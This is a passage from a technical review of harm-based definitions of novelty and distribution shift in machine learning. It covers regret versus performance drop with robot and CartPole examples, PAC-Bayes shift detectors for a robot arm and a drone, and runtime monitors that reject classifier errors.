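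Liu and Liu define their divergence as this minimum, the least regret that keeping the old decisions could cause, however the individuals changed. If it is more than the clinic can tolerate, the clinic should review its prescriptions. Even if it is zero, there may still be harm. Each drug could still be best for half the patients after every patient's best drug has switched, and keeping the old prescriptions would then leave everyone on the wrong drug. In tests on data from people with Parkinson's disease, the minimum was a lower bound on the regret they found by following individual patients. They got a closer estimate by also using the proportion of patients whose best decision had stayed the same.

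Rodriguez-Diaz, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *What is the Right Notion of Distance between Predict-then-Optimize Tasks?*, give an example where plain distance doesn't help choose between two training datasets. A program must pick the most useful item from a set, given one feature of each item. It can train on dataset A or B before working on dataset C. A standard distance, which compares the features and their labels, puts A and B equally far from C. But a model trained on A has zero regret on C, while one trained on B has a regret of nearly 4. The most useful items have the highest feature values in both A and C, but lower values in B.

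One proposed distance is a weighted sum of the difference in features, the difference in labels and a term for the quality of the decisions. In three test problems, it was a better predictor of how well a model would transfer than features and labels alone. Unlike H-divergence, this distance can be above zero when the best action is the same. The decision term compares the values that the decisions achieve, so it also registers a change that makes every option worse by the same amount.

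### The case for leaving regret out

Dissimilarity has the advantage that someone can calculate it before the agent acts, as in the polished floor example. In their later, three-dimensional version of CartPole, Boult and colleagues use 64 variables to look for novelty. An agent can compute 34 of them from the objects' starting positions before its first push. The other 30 come from speeds and prediction errors, so the agent has to wait for something to move, but not for the pole to fall.

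Regret also requires more information than a measure of difference. The robot can record how long its own route took, but calculating its regret also requires the time the best other route would have taken. H-divergence similarly requires the loss of every action in every situation. Zhao and colleagues could supply these losses for crops only by using yields from many countries to estimate what each crop would produce in a given climate. A dissimilarity score for two camera images doesn't require such estimates.

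A record of the difference itself can also serve tasks that nobody has chosen yet. The towns with rain chances of 0.1 and 0.2 have a divergence of zero for someone who loses 3 by getting wet. For someone carrying documents, who would lose 8, taking an umbrella is better once the chance of rain is above one in eight, so the best action differs between the towns and the divergence is 0.1. The original zero is useless to this second person, whereas a record of the two rain chances would serve both people. The CartPole program can ignore a change in push force as long as it only has to balance the pole. If its owner later wants the cart to stop at a particular mark, the strength of each push will probably matter.

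The umbrella example shows one reason to take seriously the warning from Boult and colleagues against deciding in advance what matters to a task. The calculation includes only rain, so if the second town also has high winds that break umbrellas, the answer stays the same and is wrong. A measure that compared the towns' whole weather records would at least show that something was different.

But Boult and colleagues gave that warning about dissimilarity, and the two towns will look the same if the comparison gives wind no weight. A person who adds up what they actually spend on umbrellas and wet clothes doesn't have to think of wind beforehand, because the total will include replacements for broken umbrellas. So regret can be measured without listing the causes that matter, as long as the losses come from experience and not from a model. Someone still has to decide which losses to count, and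 those losses have to occur before they can be measured.

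## Is a drop in performance the same as regret?

A harm-based definition can refer to worse performance or to higher regret. The two often occur together, since an agent that starts to do badly usually had a better option. But regret also depends on the best performance any agent could have achieved, which a change in the world can also alter.

### An identity

The *performance drop* is the agent's loss after a change minus its loss before it. Write L for the agent's loss and B for the lowest loss that any action or policy could achieve. The agent's regret is L − B, so the change in its regret is

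(L after − B after) − (L before − B before) = (L after − L before) − (B after − B before)

The first bracket on the right is the performance drop, and the second is the change in the best achievable loss. Rearranging gives

performance drop = change in regret + change in the best achievable loss

Suppose the best route for one of the delivery robot's errands takes 10 minutes. The robot takes 11 because it slows down too much at corners, so it has a minute of regret before anything changes. Each row of the table shows one change on its own, with times in minutes.

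| Change | Best time after | Robot's time after | Performance drop | Change in best time | Change in regret | Novel if performance must drop? | Novel if regret must rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repainted walls | 10 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| Blocked corridor | 15 | 16 | 5 | 5 | 0 | Yes | No |
| New door | 6 | 11 | 0 | −4 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Slippery floor | 12 | 18 | 7 | 2 | 5 | Yes | Yes |

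The crates count as novelty only under the performance criterion. They add five minutes to the delivery, but the robot already takes the best detour, so there is no regret. The new door counts only under the regret criterion, because the robot delivers as fast as before but could now deliver faster. The slippery floor counts under both, though two of the seven minutes lost are unavoidable and so aren't regret.

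The last column shows whether regret has *risen*. If any positive regret were enough, all four changes would count as novel, including the repainting, because the robot was already losing a minute at corners. The 2021 framework's definition of managed novelty has this weakness. With a half-minute limit on agent regret, the repainting would not be managed, although it has no effect on the robot.

Performance can also improve while regret rises. If new software cuts the robot's time from 11 minutes to 9 in the week the door opens, its regret still rises by two minutes. If the robot keeps its old software and never uses the door, and the builders later wall the door up, its time stays at 11 minutes while its regret falls from 5 to 1. Neither criterion detects that change, although it makes the building worse for deliveries.

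### Losses that no agent could avoid

Some loss in the CartPole experiment is unavoidable. The agent can push the cart left or right with a force of 10, and in some of the test worlds a steady sideways force is stronger than that. Boult and colleagues note that the pole then falls even if the agent takes the optimal action at every step. An agent that acts optimally in these worlds has zero regret, even though it fails at its task.

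These worlds contradict Boult and colleagues' claim, in the same paper, that novelties with zero regret "do not affect task performance". By the identity, that is true for a previously optimal agent only if the best achievable loss has stayed the same. Positive regret doesn't always mean that performance has changed either, although they suggest it does. Once the new door is open, a robot that kept to the old best route would still take 10 minutes but would have four minutes of regret.

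So zero regret means that the agent has nothing to gain by acting differently. That may be all an engineer needs to know when deciding whether to retrain the robot. But the owner of the building can have the crates moved, and someone relying on a regret criterion would never see a reason to move them.

### Opportunities and NovGrid's types

NovGrid's three types of change depend on the length of the best solution. If loss is simply the length of the route, they correspond to the sign of the last term in the identity:

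| NovGrid type | Best achievable loss | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier | Rises | The performance drop is larger than the rise in regret |
| Shortcut | Falls | The performance drop is smaller than the rise in regret |
| Delta | Unchanged | The performance drop equals the rise in regret |

One of NovGrid's shortcuts makes the agent move two squares at a time instead of one. The goal is now fewer steps away, but Balloch and colleagues warn that the old policy may have trouble controlling the faster agent. A change that makes the task easier could therefore lower the policy's performance, and its regret would rise by more than its performance fell.

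In *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*, Balloch, Peng and colleagues (2023) measured one change of each type with three learning agents. A run that reaches the goal scores a little under 1, and shorter routes score higher. In the shortcut test, a pool of lava that used to destroy the agent became safe to cross. Two of the agents found the new route, and their score rose from 0.972 to 0.991. The third, DreamerV2, learns a model of its world and trains its policy only on experience simulated with that model. It did not find the shortcut in 2.5 million further steps. Its old route still reached the goal, so its performance did not drop, but its regret rose by about 0.019.

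Balloch and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop. DreamerV2's model still predicted that lava was deadly, so its simulated experience never included crossing it. The policy therefore avoided the lava and never collected the evidence that would have corrected the model. The other two agents varied their routes slightly but still took more than 25,000 steps to react. A drop in performance would have forced all three to try something else.

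Whether an agent benefits from a new shortcut seems to depend on how much it explores. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, compared eleven exploration methods and found that agents using some of them discovered the lava shortcut and rose above their old performance, while agents using the others never did. Methods designed to give the agent varied experience had a larger advantage on shortcuts than on other changes.

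In the barrier test, the lava was safe at first and then became deadly, which lowered the best possible score from 0.992 to about 0.972. An agent that kept walking into the lava would score zero, so its performance would drop by 0.992, of which 0.972 is regret and 0.020 is unavoidable. Once it had learned the longer route, its performance would still be down by 0.020, but its regret would be back to zero. A performance criterion would therefore count the change as novel forever, while a regret criterion would count it only until the agent had adapted.

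With a delta change, the whole drop is regret. In the original NovGrid experiment, Balloch and colleagues trained an agent to open a door with one of two keys, then made only the other key work. Without further learning, the old policy scored 0.053. After 300,000 more steps, the agent levelled off at 0.8, below its earlier score. The best solution was as short as before, so the remaining shortfall is also regret.

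The correspondence with the identity fails when loss measures something other than route length. Suppose a new security check adds five minutes to every delivery. The best route is unchanged, so by length this is a delta, but the best achievable time rises by five minutes. The check would probably also count as what Balloch calls "nuisance novelty", a change that does not affect the optimal solution, even though it slows every delivery. The 2021 framework uses that term differently. In another NovGrid example, the change makes the agent faster when it carries nothing and slower when it carries something. Balloch and colleagues list this as a delta, but whether the two effects cancel out must depend on how far the agent has to carry the key.

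### The best compared with what?

So far, the robot's regret has been relative to the fastest route that someone with full knowledge of the building could choose. At least two other baselines are possible. One is the best choice given only the robot's sensor data, as in the framework's observation regret. The other is to keep doing what was optimal before the change, which for the robot means taking the old best route.

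Suppose the camera shows the crates and the new door before the robot sets off, but cannot show the polish. The old best route takes 17 minutes on the polished floor. When crates block that route, a robot that keeps to it waits for someone to clear them and arrives after 40 minutes. The table gives each comparator's time after the change and, in brackets, the resulting change in the robot's regret.

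| Change | Robot | Best with full knowledge | Best from the observations | Old best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repainted walls | 11 | 10 (0) | 10 (0) | 10 (0) |
| Blocked corridor | 16 | 15 (0) | 15 (0) | 40 (−25) |
| New door | 11 | 6 (4) | 6 (4) | 10 (0) |
| Slippery floor | 18 | 12 (5) | 17 (0) | 17 (0) |

The identity holds in every column if we replace "best achievable loss" with the comparator's loss, but how much of the drop counts as regret depends on the comparator. If the comparator has full knowledge, the slippery floor raises the robot's regret by five minutes. If the comparator is the best choice given the observations, the floor adds no regret, and all seven lost minutes count as unavoidable.

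The old best route is a poor comparator for deciding what is novel, because none of the four changes raises regret measured against it. It does show how much the robot has gained by adapting. When the crates are there, the robot takes 24 minutes less than it would on the old route, so its "regret" is negative.

The observation-based comparator is hard to define because it depends on how much the comparator has had time to learn. On the first morning, an agent with the robot's sensors has no reason to avoid the polished corridor. After a week of skidding, a good agent with the same sensors would take the 12-minute route. If the robot still takes 18 minutes, its regret has risen by five minutes, so the floor becomes novel under a regret criterion even though it has not changed again.

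CartPole has the same ambiguity. Boult and colleagues treat world regret and observation regret as equal there because no hidden object, such as an invisible pendulum, interacts with the cart or the pole. But the program observes only positions and speeds, so a single observation does not reveal the sideways force. The comparator must therefore know the force already or have worked it out from earlier steps.

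A comparator can also share some of the agent's limitations. In *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024) divide an agent into a part that extracts features from an image and a part that chooses actions from those features. They trained agents in small mazes where the colour of a key and its door depended on where the door was. In the test mazes, the key and door were always grey, but the mazes were no harder to solve, so nearly all of any drop in performance was regret.

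An agent trained on the full images had almost no regret in the training mazes and 0.91 in the grey ones, on a scale where the largest possible regret is 1. When Hüyük and colleagues kept the part that extracts features and retrained only the part that chooses actions, regret fell by 0.65. The other 0.26 disappeared only when they retrained both parts. So the agent's regret is 0.65 compared with the best agent that extracts the same features, and 0.91 compared with one trained from scratch in the new mazes. For an agent whose images left out the door, only 0.23 of a total regret of 0.84 was due to its choice of actions.

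*Where Should Learning Live?* (2026) uses the same arithmetic for systems that can adapt through text, their parameters or both. Regret against a stronger comparator equals regret against a weaker one plus the gap between the two comparators. A regret figure therefore means little without a named comparator.

Often nobody knows the best achievable loss, so researchers have to use a substitute. Hüyük and colleagues train a second agent directly in the new environment. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) compares an agent's reward with the highest reward that another agent received over several attempts in the same environment. A third program uses this estimate to generate environments in which the first agent has high regret. If the program maximized the first agent's loss instead, it could wall off the goal. Doing that does not produce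 high estimated regret, because both agents fail and the estimate is zero. But the estimate is also zero if both agents overlook the same new door.

### One symbol for two actions

The double meaning of a* in the framework's regret formula comes from mixing up two of these comparators. In the CartPole test, Boult and colleagues use the symbol both for the best action in the new world and for the action of an agent that was optimal in the old one. Read literally, that agent's regret is

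R(x, a*) = ℓ(x, a*) − ℓ(x, a*) = 0

So no change could ever cause this agent any regret, not even the sideways force that makes it drop the pole. The two actions need two symbols. If *w* is the old world and *w′* the new one, the repaired formula is

R(w′, x, a_old) = ℓ(w′, x, a_old) − ℓ(w′, x, a_new)

where a_old is the best action on *x* in *w*, and a_new is the best action on *x* in *w′*. The loss also has to refer to the new world, because the same push from the same position can have different results in the two worlds. Boult and colleagues did include the world state in the loss in the 2020 version, but they used a single a* there too.

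Judging one action at a time can still miss harm that builds up slowly. In CartPole, a wrong push may tilt the pole a little further without passing the limit, so if the loss covers only the next step, its regret is zero. By the time the pole is about to pass 12 degrees, perhaps neither push can save it, and the regret is zero again. A safer version compares whole runs:

regret of the old policy = L(w′, π_old) − L(w′, π_new)

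Here L is the average loss over a run, and π_old and π_new are the best policies for the old and new worlds. For a robot that always takes the old best route, the repaired formula gives a regret of 0 minutes for the repainting, 25 for the crates, 4 for the door and 5 for the polish. The crates now cause the most regret, although they caused no extra regret for the actual robot, because it takes a detour when it meets an obstacle. The formula measures how much an agent would lose by not adapting, which is what the CartPole test was meant to find out. It may be a poor guide to the regret of an agent that does adapt.

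Boult and colleagues' reward charts for CartPole show only the first term of this formula, the old policy's performance in each new world. When the best achievable reward is the same in both worlds, the drop in reward equals the regret. When the sideways force is stronger than the push, the charts show a large drop, but they cannot show how much of it a better policy would have avoided.

Hüyük and colleagues point out the same problem in their setting, where comparing a policy with itself would make the estimated regret "equal to zero identically". They avoid this by comparing a policy trained in the old environment with one trained in the new environment. They distinguish the resulting *generalization regret* from an older measure, *generalization error*, which is a performance drop because it compares the old policy's performance in the two environments. Subtracting the estimated regret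 from the error leaves the difference between what training achieves in the old environment and in the new one. If training finds the best policy in each, this difference is the change in the best achievable loss.

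## Who defines a shift by the harm it does?

Alec Farid, Sushant Veer and colleagues at Princeton University, who wrote *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts*, define a robot as out of distribution only if its expected performance is worse than on its training distribution. Ido Greenberg and Shie Mannor had already built a detector for falling rewards, but according to Farid and colleagues it gave no statistical guarantees on detection.

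### A rise in expected cost

The definition uses the policy's *expected cost*, which is its average cost over all the environments that a distribution could produce. Every cost lies between 0 and 1. If π is the policy, D the training distribution and D′ the new one, then D′ is out of distribution if and only if

C(π, D′) > C(π, D)

If the expected cost is the same or lower, D′ is *within distribution*.

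A policy has only one expected cost on a given distribution, so a rise in that cost proves that the distribution has changed. But a distribution can also change a great deal without raising the cost, and excluding those changes from the definition is a choice. Farid and colleagues give the example of a drone whose policy is insensitive to colour and lighting. They want its detector to go off when there are more obstacles but not when the lighting changes.

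The criterion is a drop in performance, not a rise in regret, so it includes the delivery robot's blocked corridor but not its new door. Any rise in expected loss counts, whereas some monitors of deployed predictors count a shift as harmful only when the expected loss rises by more than a stated amount.

### A bound on the training cost

Nobody can observe the expected training cost directly, because the robot trains on only a sample of environments. Its average cost in that sample is probably lower than the expected cost, since training selected a policy that does well there. Farid and colleagues correct for this with a *PAC-Bayes bound* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), an upper limit on the expected cost that holds with high probability.

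The designer starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible policies, and must choose it before seeing the training environments. Training on *m* environments turns the prior into a new distribution over policies, the posterior. The designer draws one policy from the posterior and keeps it. With probability at least 1 − δ,

C(π, D) ≤ average training cost + √R

where R = (D₂ + ln(2√m ÷ (δ/2)³)) ÷ 2m

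D₂, the Rényi divergence, measures how far training has moved the posterior from the prior. A large move weakens the bound because it gives the policy more room to overfit the sampled environments. More environments tighten the bound. If δ is 0.01, the margin √R is at least 0.14 with 500 environments and at least 0.033 with 10,000. Training minimises the sum of the average cost and this margin to find a policy that performs well and has a strong guarantee.

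Most PAC-Bayes bounds limit the average cost of the policies in the posterior. To compare new costs with such a bound, the robot would have to run many policies in each new environment. Farid and colleagues use a recent "derandomized" bound, which covers the single policy that the robot runs.

### Testing the new costs

The robot then runs its policy in *n* new environments and records the costs. If their average is well above the bound, the expected cost has probably risen. Farid and colleagues offer two ways to decide how far above the bound the average must be.

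One is a *p-value*, the probability of an average cost at least this high if the new distribution were harmless. They show that

p ≤ exp(−2nτ²)

where τ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the bound. If p is below a chosen level, such as 0.05, the detector reports a shift.

The other is a *confidence interval*. It subtracts from the new average cost both the training bound and a margin for luck in the new sample:

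ΔC = average new cost − bound − √(ln(1/δ′) ÷ 2n)

If ΔC is positive, the expected cost has risen, with confidence 1 − δ − δ′.

Suppose the delivery robot's cost is 1 for a late parcel and 0 otherwise, and its bound is 0.1, so it should be late on at most one trip in ten. It makes ten trips in a building it has never seen and is late on five. Then τ is 0.4 and p is at most exp(−3.2), or about 0.04, so the p-value test reports a shift. Suppose the confidence interval allows a 1 per cent chance of error in the training bound and 4 per cent in the new sample. Then ΔC is 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.401, which is just below zero, so this test would report a shift only if at least six parcels were late.

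Both tests are cautious. A robot that is late one time in ten would be late on four or more of ten trips only 1.3 per cent of the time, yet neither test flags a shift when four of the ten trips are late. Their formulas rely on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any cost between 0 and 1 and so doesn't use the fact that these costs are all 0 or 1.

The detectors can also report that the robot is within distribution if the new costs are far enough below a matching lower bound on the training cost. Otherwise, they return "unknown". Farid and colleagues prove that neither detector can give both definite answers for the same data.

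A robot with a good training record is hard to label "within distribution". With ten trips and the same error rates, the lower bound on its training cost would have to be about 0.4 for it to get that label, because even ten perfect trips could be luck. If the lower bound were 0.05, the confidence-interval test would need about 640 perfect trips.

The guarantees are also narrower than they may sound. A false positive rate of 5 per cent means that the detector flags at most 5 per cent of samples from a harmless distribution, though one remark in the paper wrongly describes it as a limit on the share of alarms that are false. If one building in a hundred is harmful, false alarms could outnumber true ones by about five to one. The guaranteed false negative rate covers only harmful distributions that the detector labels "within distribution", so a harmful one that it labels "unknown" doesn't count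 as a miss.

### Mugs, bowls and a drone

Farid and colleagues tested the detectors on a robot arm and a drone, in simulation and on hardware. They trained the arm to pick up mugs using depth images from an overhead camera. The cost was 0 if the arm raised the mug by 10 centimetres without the gripper's palm touching it, and 1 otherwise. They report a bound of 0.1 at δ = 0.01 after training on 500 simulated mugs. This is lower than the 0.14 margin their printed formula gives for 500 environments, so they presumably used a tighter version, such as one they mention in an appendix.

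In training, the mugs stood within a square 10 centimetres across. For the tests, Farid and colleagues enlarged the square step by step. In simulation, with 20 sets of ten mugs for each size, the detectors reported a shift once the square was 40 centimetres across. With the real arm and ten mugs for each size, they reported one only at 50 centimetres. When the arm had to pick up bowls instead of mugs, the detectors reported a shift after four bowls in simulation and three in reality.

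The drone flew through a field of upright cylinders. Its policy took a depth image and chose one of several recorded manoeuvres. The cost fell with the drone's closest distance to an obstacle, from 1 on contact to 0 at a set distance (50 centimetres in the main simulations). Farid and colleagues used 10,000 simulated environments to train the prior and another 10,000 for the posterior. They then varied the number of obstacles and the gaps between them, and drew 2,000 sets of ten environments at each level of difficulty.

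With both permitted error rates set at 5 per cent, neither detector returned a wrong definite result at any level. But both returned "unknown" for many sets whose costs were close to those in training. Raising the rates to 40 per cent changed some of those results to definite ones.

For comparison, Farid and colleagues ran two common detectors that measure how strongly the drone's network favours its chosen manoeuvre and flag an environment when that preference is weak. In one test, the course had four randomly placed obstacles instead of the nine in training, and the expected cost was only 0.02 lower.

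| Detector | Share of test sets flagged |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 100% |
| MaxLogit | 98.6% |
| Cost-based detectors | 0.1% |

Whether the first two rows are errors depends on the definition. The obstacles had changed, so under a dissimilarity-based definition these two detectors were right almost every time. They also caught more of the small harmful shifts than the cost-based detectors. But they flagged too many new samples from the training distribution, which is a fault under either definition.

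The real drone made ten flights in each setting, with the cost now reaching zero at 30 centimetres. Neither detector reported a shift on a course with fewer obstacles, and both treated the move from simulation to reality as harmless. The evidence of a shift grew as a fan blew harder across the course, and both detectors reported one when the wind reached its full speed of about 5 metres per second. The drone's depth image does not show wind, so a detector that uses only the policy's output could not have found this shift.

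On a harder course with smaller gaps, the detectors did not reach the 95 per cent threshold. The p-value test gave a confidence of 81 per cent, which implies that the average cost was about 0.29 above the bound. Reaching the threshold in ten flights requires an excess of 0.39. If the excess had stayed at 0.29, about 18 flights would have been enough. That is a modest number for a laboratory drone, but each flight carries a raised risk of collision.

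### Better conditions count as familiar

The drone never trained on courses with four obstacles, but they count as "within distribution" because it performs as well on them as it did in training. An empty hall would count for the same reason. The label therefore doesn't have its usual meaning in machine learning, and "no worse than training" would be more accurate.

Defining a shift by the harm it does makes the relation between two distributions one-sided. Suppose a policy does worse in a crowded room than in an empty one. The crowded room is then out of distribution for a robot that trained in the empty room, but the empty room is within distribution for a robot with the same policy that trained in the crowded room. Most measures of difference would show a change in both directions.

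An average can also hide harm. Suppose the delivery robot used to be late on 10 per cent of its trips, spread across the building. A faster lift then makes it punctual everywhere except in one wing, where a new carpet makes it late every time. If that wing receives 8 per cent of the parcels, the overall share of late deliveries falls from 10 to 8 per cent. Under a definition based on average performance, the new conditions count as within distribution, even though people in that wing now get every parcel late.

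Whether a change is harmful also depends on the cost function. Farid and colleagues trained drones with five safety distances, from 10 centimetres to a metre. Suppose a drone used to stay a metre away from obstacles, and a change in the course brings it to within 20 centimetres of one. The cost stays at zero with the shortest safety distance, so the change is harmless, but it rises to 0.8 with the longest.

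### Inputs that a classifier gets wrong

Researchers working on image classifiers have proposed a similar criterion for single inputs. A *runtime monitor* is a program that checks a classifier's predictions while it is in use and discards those that look unsafe. Researchers often test such monitors by how well they separate images like the training data from other images. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should instead separate right predictions from wrong ones.

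They define a classifier's *model scope* as the set of inputs that it classifies correctly:

scope of f = all inputs x for which f(x) is the correct answer

All other inputs are *out of model scope*. A perfect monitor rejects exactly these inputs, so a classifier with a different scope needs a different monitor.

They object to the usual approach partly because nobody can say where "out of distribution" begins. When they brightened a set of test images in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94 per cent on the originals to 80, 55 and then 38 per cent. Researchers can check whether the classifier got each image right, even though it is unclear which step takes the images out of the distribution.

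Guérin and colleagues also tested whether a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would make a classifier safe. Their experiments paired two neural networks with 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Some showed new classes of object, some had altered brightness or sharpness, and some contained adversarial changes designed to cause mistakes. Because the researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a detector that never confused familiar and unfamiliar images.

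Even with new classes, where every prediction is wrong by definition, this detector missed more than 7 per cent of the classifier's errors in most tests. The missed errors were on familiar images. With altered and adversarial images, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct predictions. The percentages depend on the mixture of images, because mistakes on familiar images make up a larger share of errors when a test contains fewer unfamiliar ones. But an unfamiliar image that the classifier gets right is not an error in any mixture.

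The choice of criterion also affected which monitor looked best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors across 54 combinations of network and images. The Outside-the-Box monitor clearly caught the largest share of the classifiers' errors but did not stand out at catching unfamiliar images.

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, use the same criterion but keep the old name "out-of-distribution detection" and add "model-specific" to it. They label an input +1 if the deployed classifier gets it right and −1 if not, and the detector should reject every −1. They wanted to settle a disagreement about images of known objects in an unfamiliar style, such as a sketch of a dog. Some researchers wanted detectors to reject all such images, and others wanted classifiers to accept them all.

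Averly and Chao show that either rule would be wasteful or risky. On one collection of images in unfamiliar styles, a standard network was right 36 per cent of the time, while CLIP, a version of the same network with broader training, was right 61 per cent of the time. One network may therefore need to reject a sketch that the other should accept. Of the five scores they tried, the simplest, a network's confidence in its own answer, was generally the best at separating right answers from wrong ones on both familiar images and images in unfamiliar styles. No score was consistently best for new classes of object.

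### Error without change

Unlike Farid and colleagues' definition, these definitions for single inputs do not compare performance with an earlier baseline. Farid and colleagues compare the new cost with the training cost, which already includes the robot's ordinary mistakes. If a classifier is 94 per cent accurate and stays that way, it has not suffered a shift under their definition, but under Averly and Chao's, the 6 per cent of inputs it misclassifies should be rejected even though nothing has changed.

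Even a training image is out of a network's scope if the network misclassifies it. One of the networks that Guérin and colleagues used misclassifies 127 of its 50,000 training images. Guérin and colleagues recommend leaving such images out when building a monitor. In their tests with a simplified version of Outside-the-Box, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75 to 77 per cent, with almost no increase in false alarms.

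Whether an input is out of scope therefore depends on the classifier's answer, and the input need not be novel. Guérin and colleagues avoid a contradiction by giving this property a separate name, but Averly and Chao's choice of name is open to the objection that they have only relabelled error.

Guérin and colleagues also mention a definition much closer to the one for robots. A *set* of images is out of distribution if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a threshold the user chooses. They consider this definition unambiguous once the threshold is set, and suggest using it to detect a decline in performance over time. But they set it aside because a monitor has to decide about one image at a time.

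*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set a monitor's threshold, uses the single-input criterion. It counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the inputs are in distribution.

Some of the same researchers later separated the two ideas again. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, with Guérin among them, study software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They distinguish three kinds of monitor:

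| Monitor | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Whether the aircraft is in the conditions that its designers specified, such as the right angle of approach |
| Out of distribution | Whether the image differs from the training images |
| Out of model scope | Whether the software's internal signals or output suggest a mistake |

In this scheme "out of distribution" again refers only to the input, and only the third monitor must be judged by whether predictions are correct. Dario and colleagues must also define "correct", because the software draws a box around the runway and no box is perfect. They require the predicted box and the true one to overlap by at least 70 per cent of the area the two cover together. Most applications require 50 per cent, and under that rule some out-of-scope images would count as in scope.

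*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) keeps the phrase "out of model scope" but defines it without reference to error. An image is in scope if the network's internal representation of it contains the meaningful features on which the network's position estimate is known to rely. Whether the estimate is correct doesn't matter, so an image whose representation lacks those features is out of scope even if the network happens to estimate the position correctly. This definition is no longer based on harm, but it has the practical advantage that a monitor can check for the features without knowing the correct position.

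### Agents whose plans fail

Researchers who build planning agents often describe novelty in terms of failure too, though their formal definitions rarely require it. Goel, Shukla and colleagues (2022) come closest to requiring it in *RAPid-Learn*. They describe novelties as sudden and unexpected changes that can cause an *execution impasse*, in which a step of the agent's plan fails. Their formal definition lists new objects, properties, states and actions missing from the agent's knowledge. They then assume that these changes do cause an impasse.

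Their agent lives in a grid world based on the game Minecraft and has to make a pogo stick, which requires rubber. It can already get rubber from an ordinary tree with a tap. In the altered world, it can get rubber only by placing the tap next to a new kind of tree. When it tries to extract rubber the old way, it gets none. The agent compares this result with the expected effect, finds a mismatch, and starts to learn a replacement for the failed step by trial and error.

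This test responds to the failure of a planned step, not to a worse result overall. If a new kind of tree yielded rubber in the old way but took ten times as long, the step would still have its expected effect and there would be no impasse. The test would also miss a new tree that the plan never uses. So *RAPid-Learn* detects a narrower class of changes than Farid and colleagues' definition covers, but it can detect them after a single failed step.

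In a later paper from the same laboratory at Tufts University, *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues call an aspect of the environment novel for an agent if the agent cannot derive it from what it knows. For example, a mass spectrometer may be novel to a patient but familiar to the doctor who uses it. Under this definition, novelty depends on the agent's knowledge, not on any harm to its performance.

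Novelties are then sorted into types by their effect on the task. Suppose an unknown "supplier" appears in the pogo-stick world. The novelty is *prohibitive* if the agent can no longer finish its task without knowing about the supplier, and *beneficial* if that knowledge allows a shorter plan. It is *obstructive* if it makes one of the agent's known actions fail, whether or not the plan includes that action. It is a *nuisance*, in yet another sense of the word, if knowing about it leads to no better plan.

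The prohibitive and beneficial types resemble regret more than a performance drop. A novelty is prohibitive only if some plan would succeed once the agent knew about it, so a change that makes the pogo stick impossible for any agent to build doesn't qualify. The delivery robot's new door would be beneficial even if the robot ignored it. The agent in this paper investigates a novelty mainly when it has trouble with its task, because there could be endless harmless novelties. This rule limits what the agent investigates but doesn't change the definition of novelty.

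*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* addresses a similar problem, that an agent's performance can collapse after a sudden change. But it defines novelty as a sudden, permanent and unanticipated change in what the agent observes or in how the world responds to its actions. Its tests include a road-crossing game in which the cars change colour and a submarine game in which the oxygen never runs out, which should make the game easier. The detector flagged both changes almost immediately, and both count as novelty under the paper's definition. The paper rejects falling rewards as a signal, partly because the warning may come too late.

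The table compares the definitions that depend on performance with the two from planning and world models that don't. "Known" refers to when someone can establish that the definition applies, which may be later than a monitor's first guess.

| Definition | Whose performance | Against what baseline | Applies to | Known before or after acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farid and colleagues: out of distribution | One fixed policy | Its own expected cost in training | A distribution | After, usually over several runs |
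| Guérin and colleagues: out of model scope | One classifier | The correct answer | One input | After someone supplies the answer |
| Guérin and colleagues: set-level alternative | One classifier | An accuracy threshold chosen by the user | A set of inputs | After someone supplies the answers |
| Averly and Chao: model-specific rejection | The deployed classifier | The correct label | One input | After someone supplies the label |
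| *RAPid-Learn*: novelty with an impasse | One planning agent | The expected effect of a planned step | A change in the world | After the step fails |
| *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework*: novelty | Nobody's; performance only sorts the types | What the agent can derive from its knowledge | An aspect of the world | Possibly before, if the agent can perceive it |
| *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*: novelty | Nobody's | The observations and dynamics in training | A lasting change in the world | Before, if it is visible; otherwise after an action reveals it |

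## How is a detectable but harmless change treated?

After the repainting, the delivery robot's camera shows green walls, but its deliveries take as long as before. Under a harm-based definition, any report of the paint is a false alarm. The 2021 framework counts the paint as a managed novelty, but also allows it to be classed as a nuisance novelty.

Whether the novelty is "managed" or a "nuisance" depends on how the owner scores the robot. If regret counts only delivery time, world regret and observation regret are both zero, and the novelty is managed. Suppose the owner also adds ten minutes to world regret whenever the robot fails to report a change. A robot that delivers on time without reporting the paint then has a world regret of ten minutes and an observation regret of zero. Because only one of the two regrets is zero, the paint is now a nuisance. If the robot reports the paint, world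 regret is zero again and the paint is managed.

The robot can see the paint, so it can avoid the penalty. In the 2021 example from Boult and colleagues, the second cart and pole were hidden, so an agent could avoid the penalty only by luck.

### CartPole in three dimensions

In 2022 Boult and colleagues ran an experiment that scored a program separately on balancing a pole and on reporting change. In their three-dimensional CartPole, the pole stands on a cart that slides around a walled floor while balls fly around and sometimes hit it. At each step the program pushes the cart forwards, backwards, left or right, or does nothing. Its performance is the share of an episode's 200 steps for which the pole stays up. For each episode the program also reports the probability that the world has changed.

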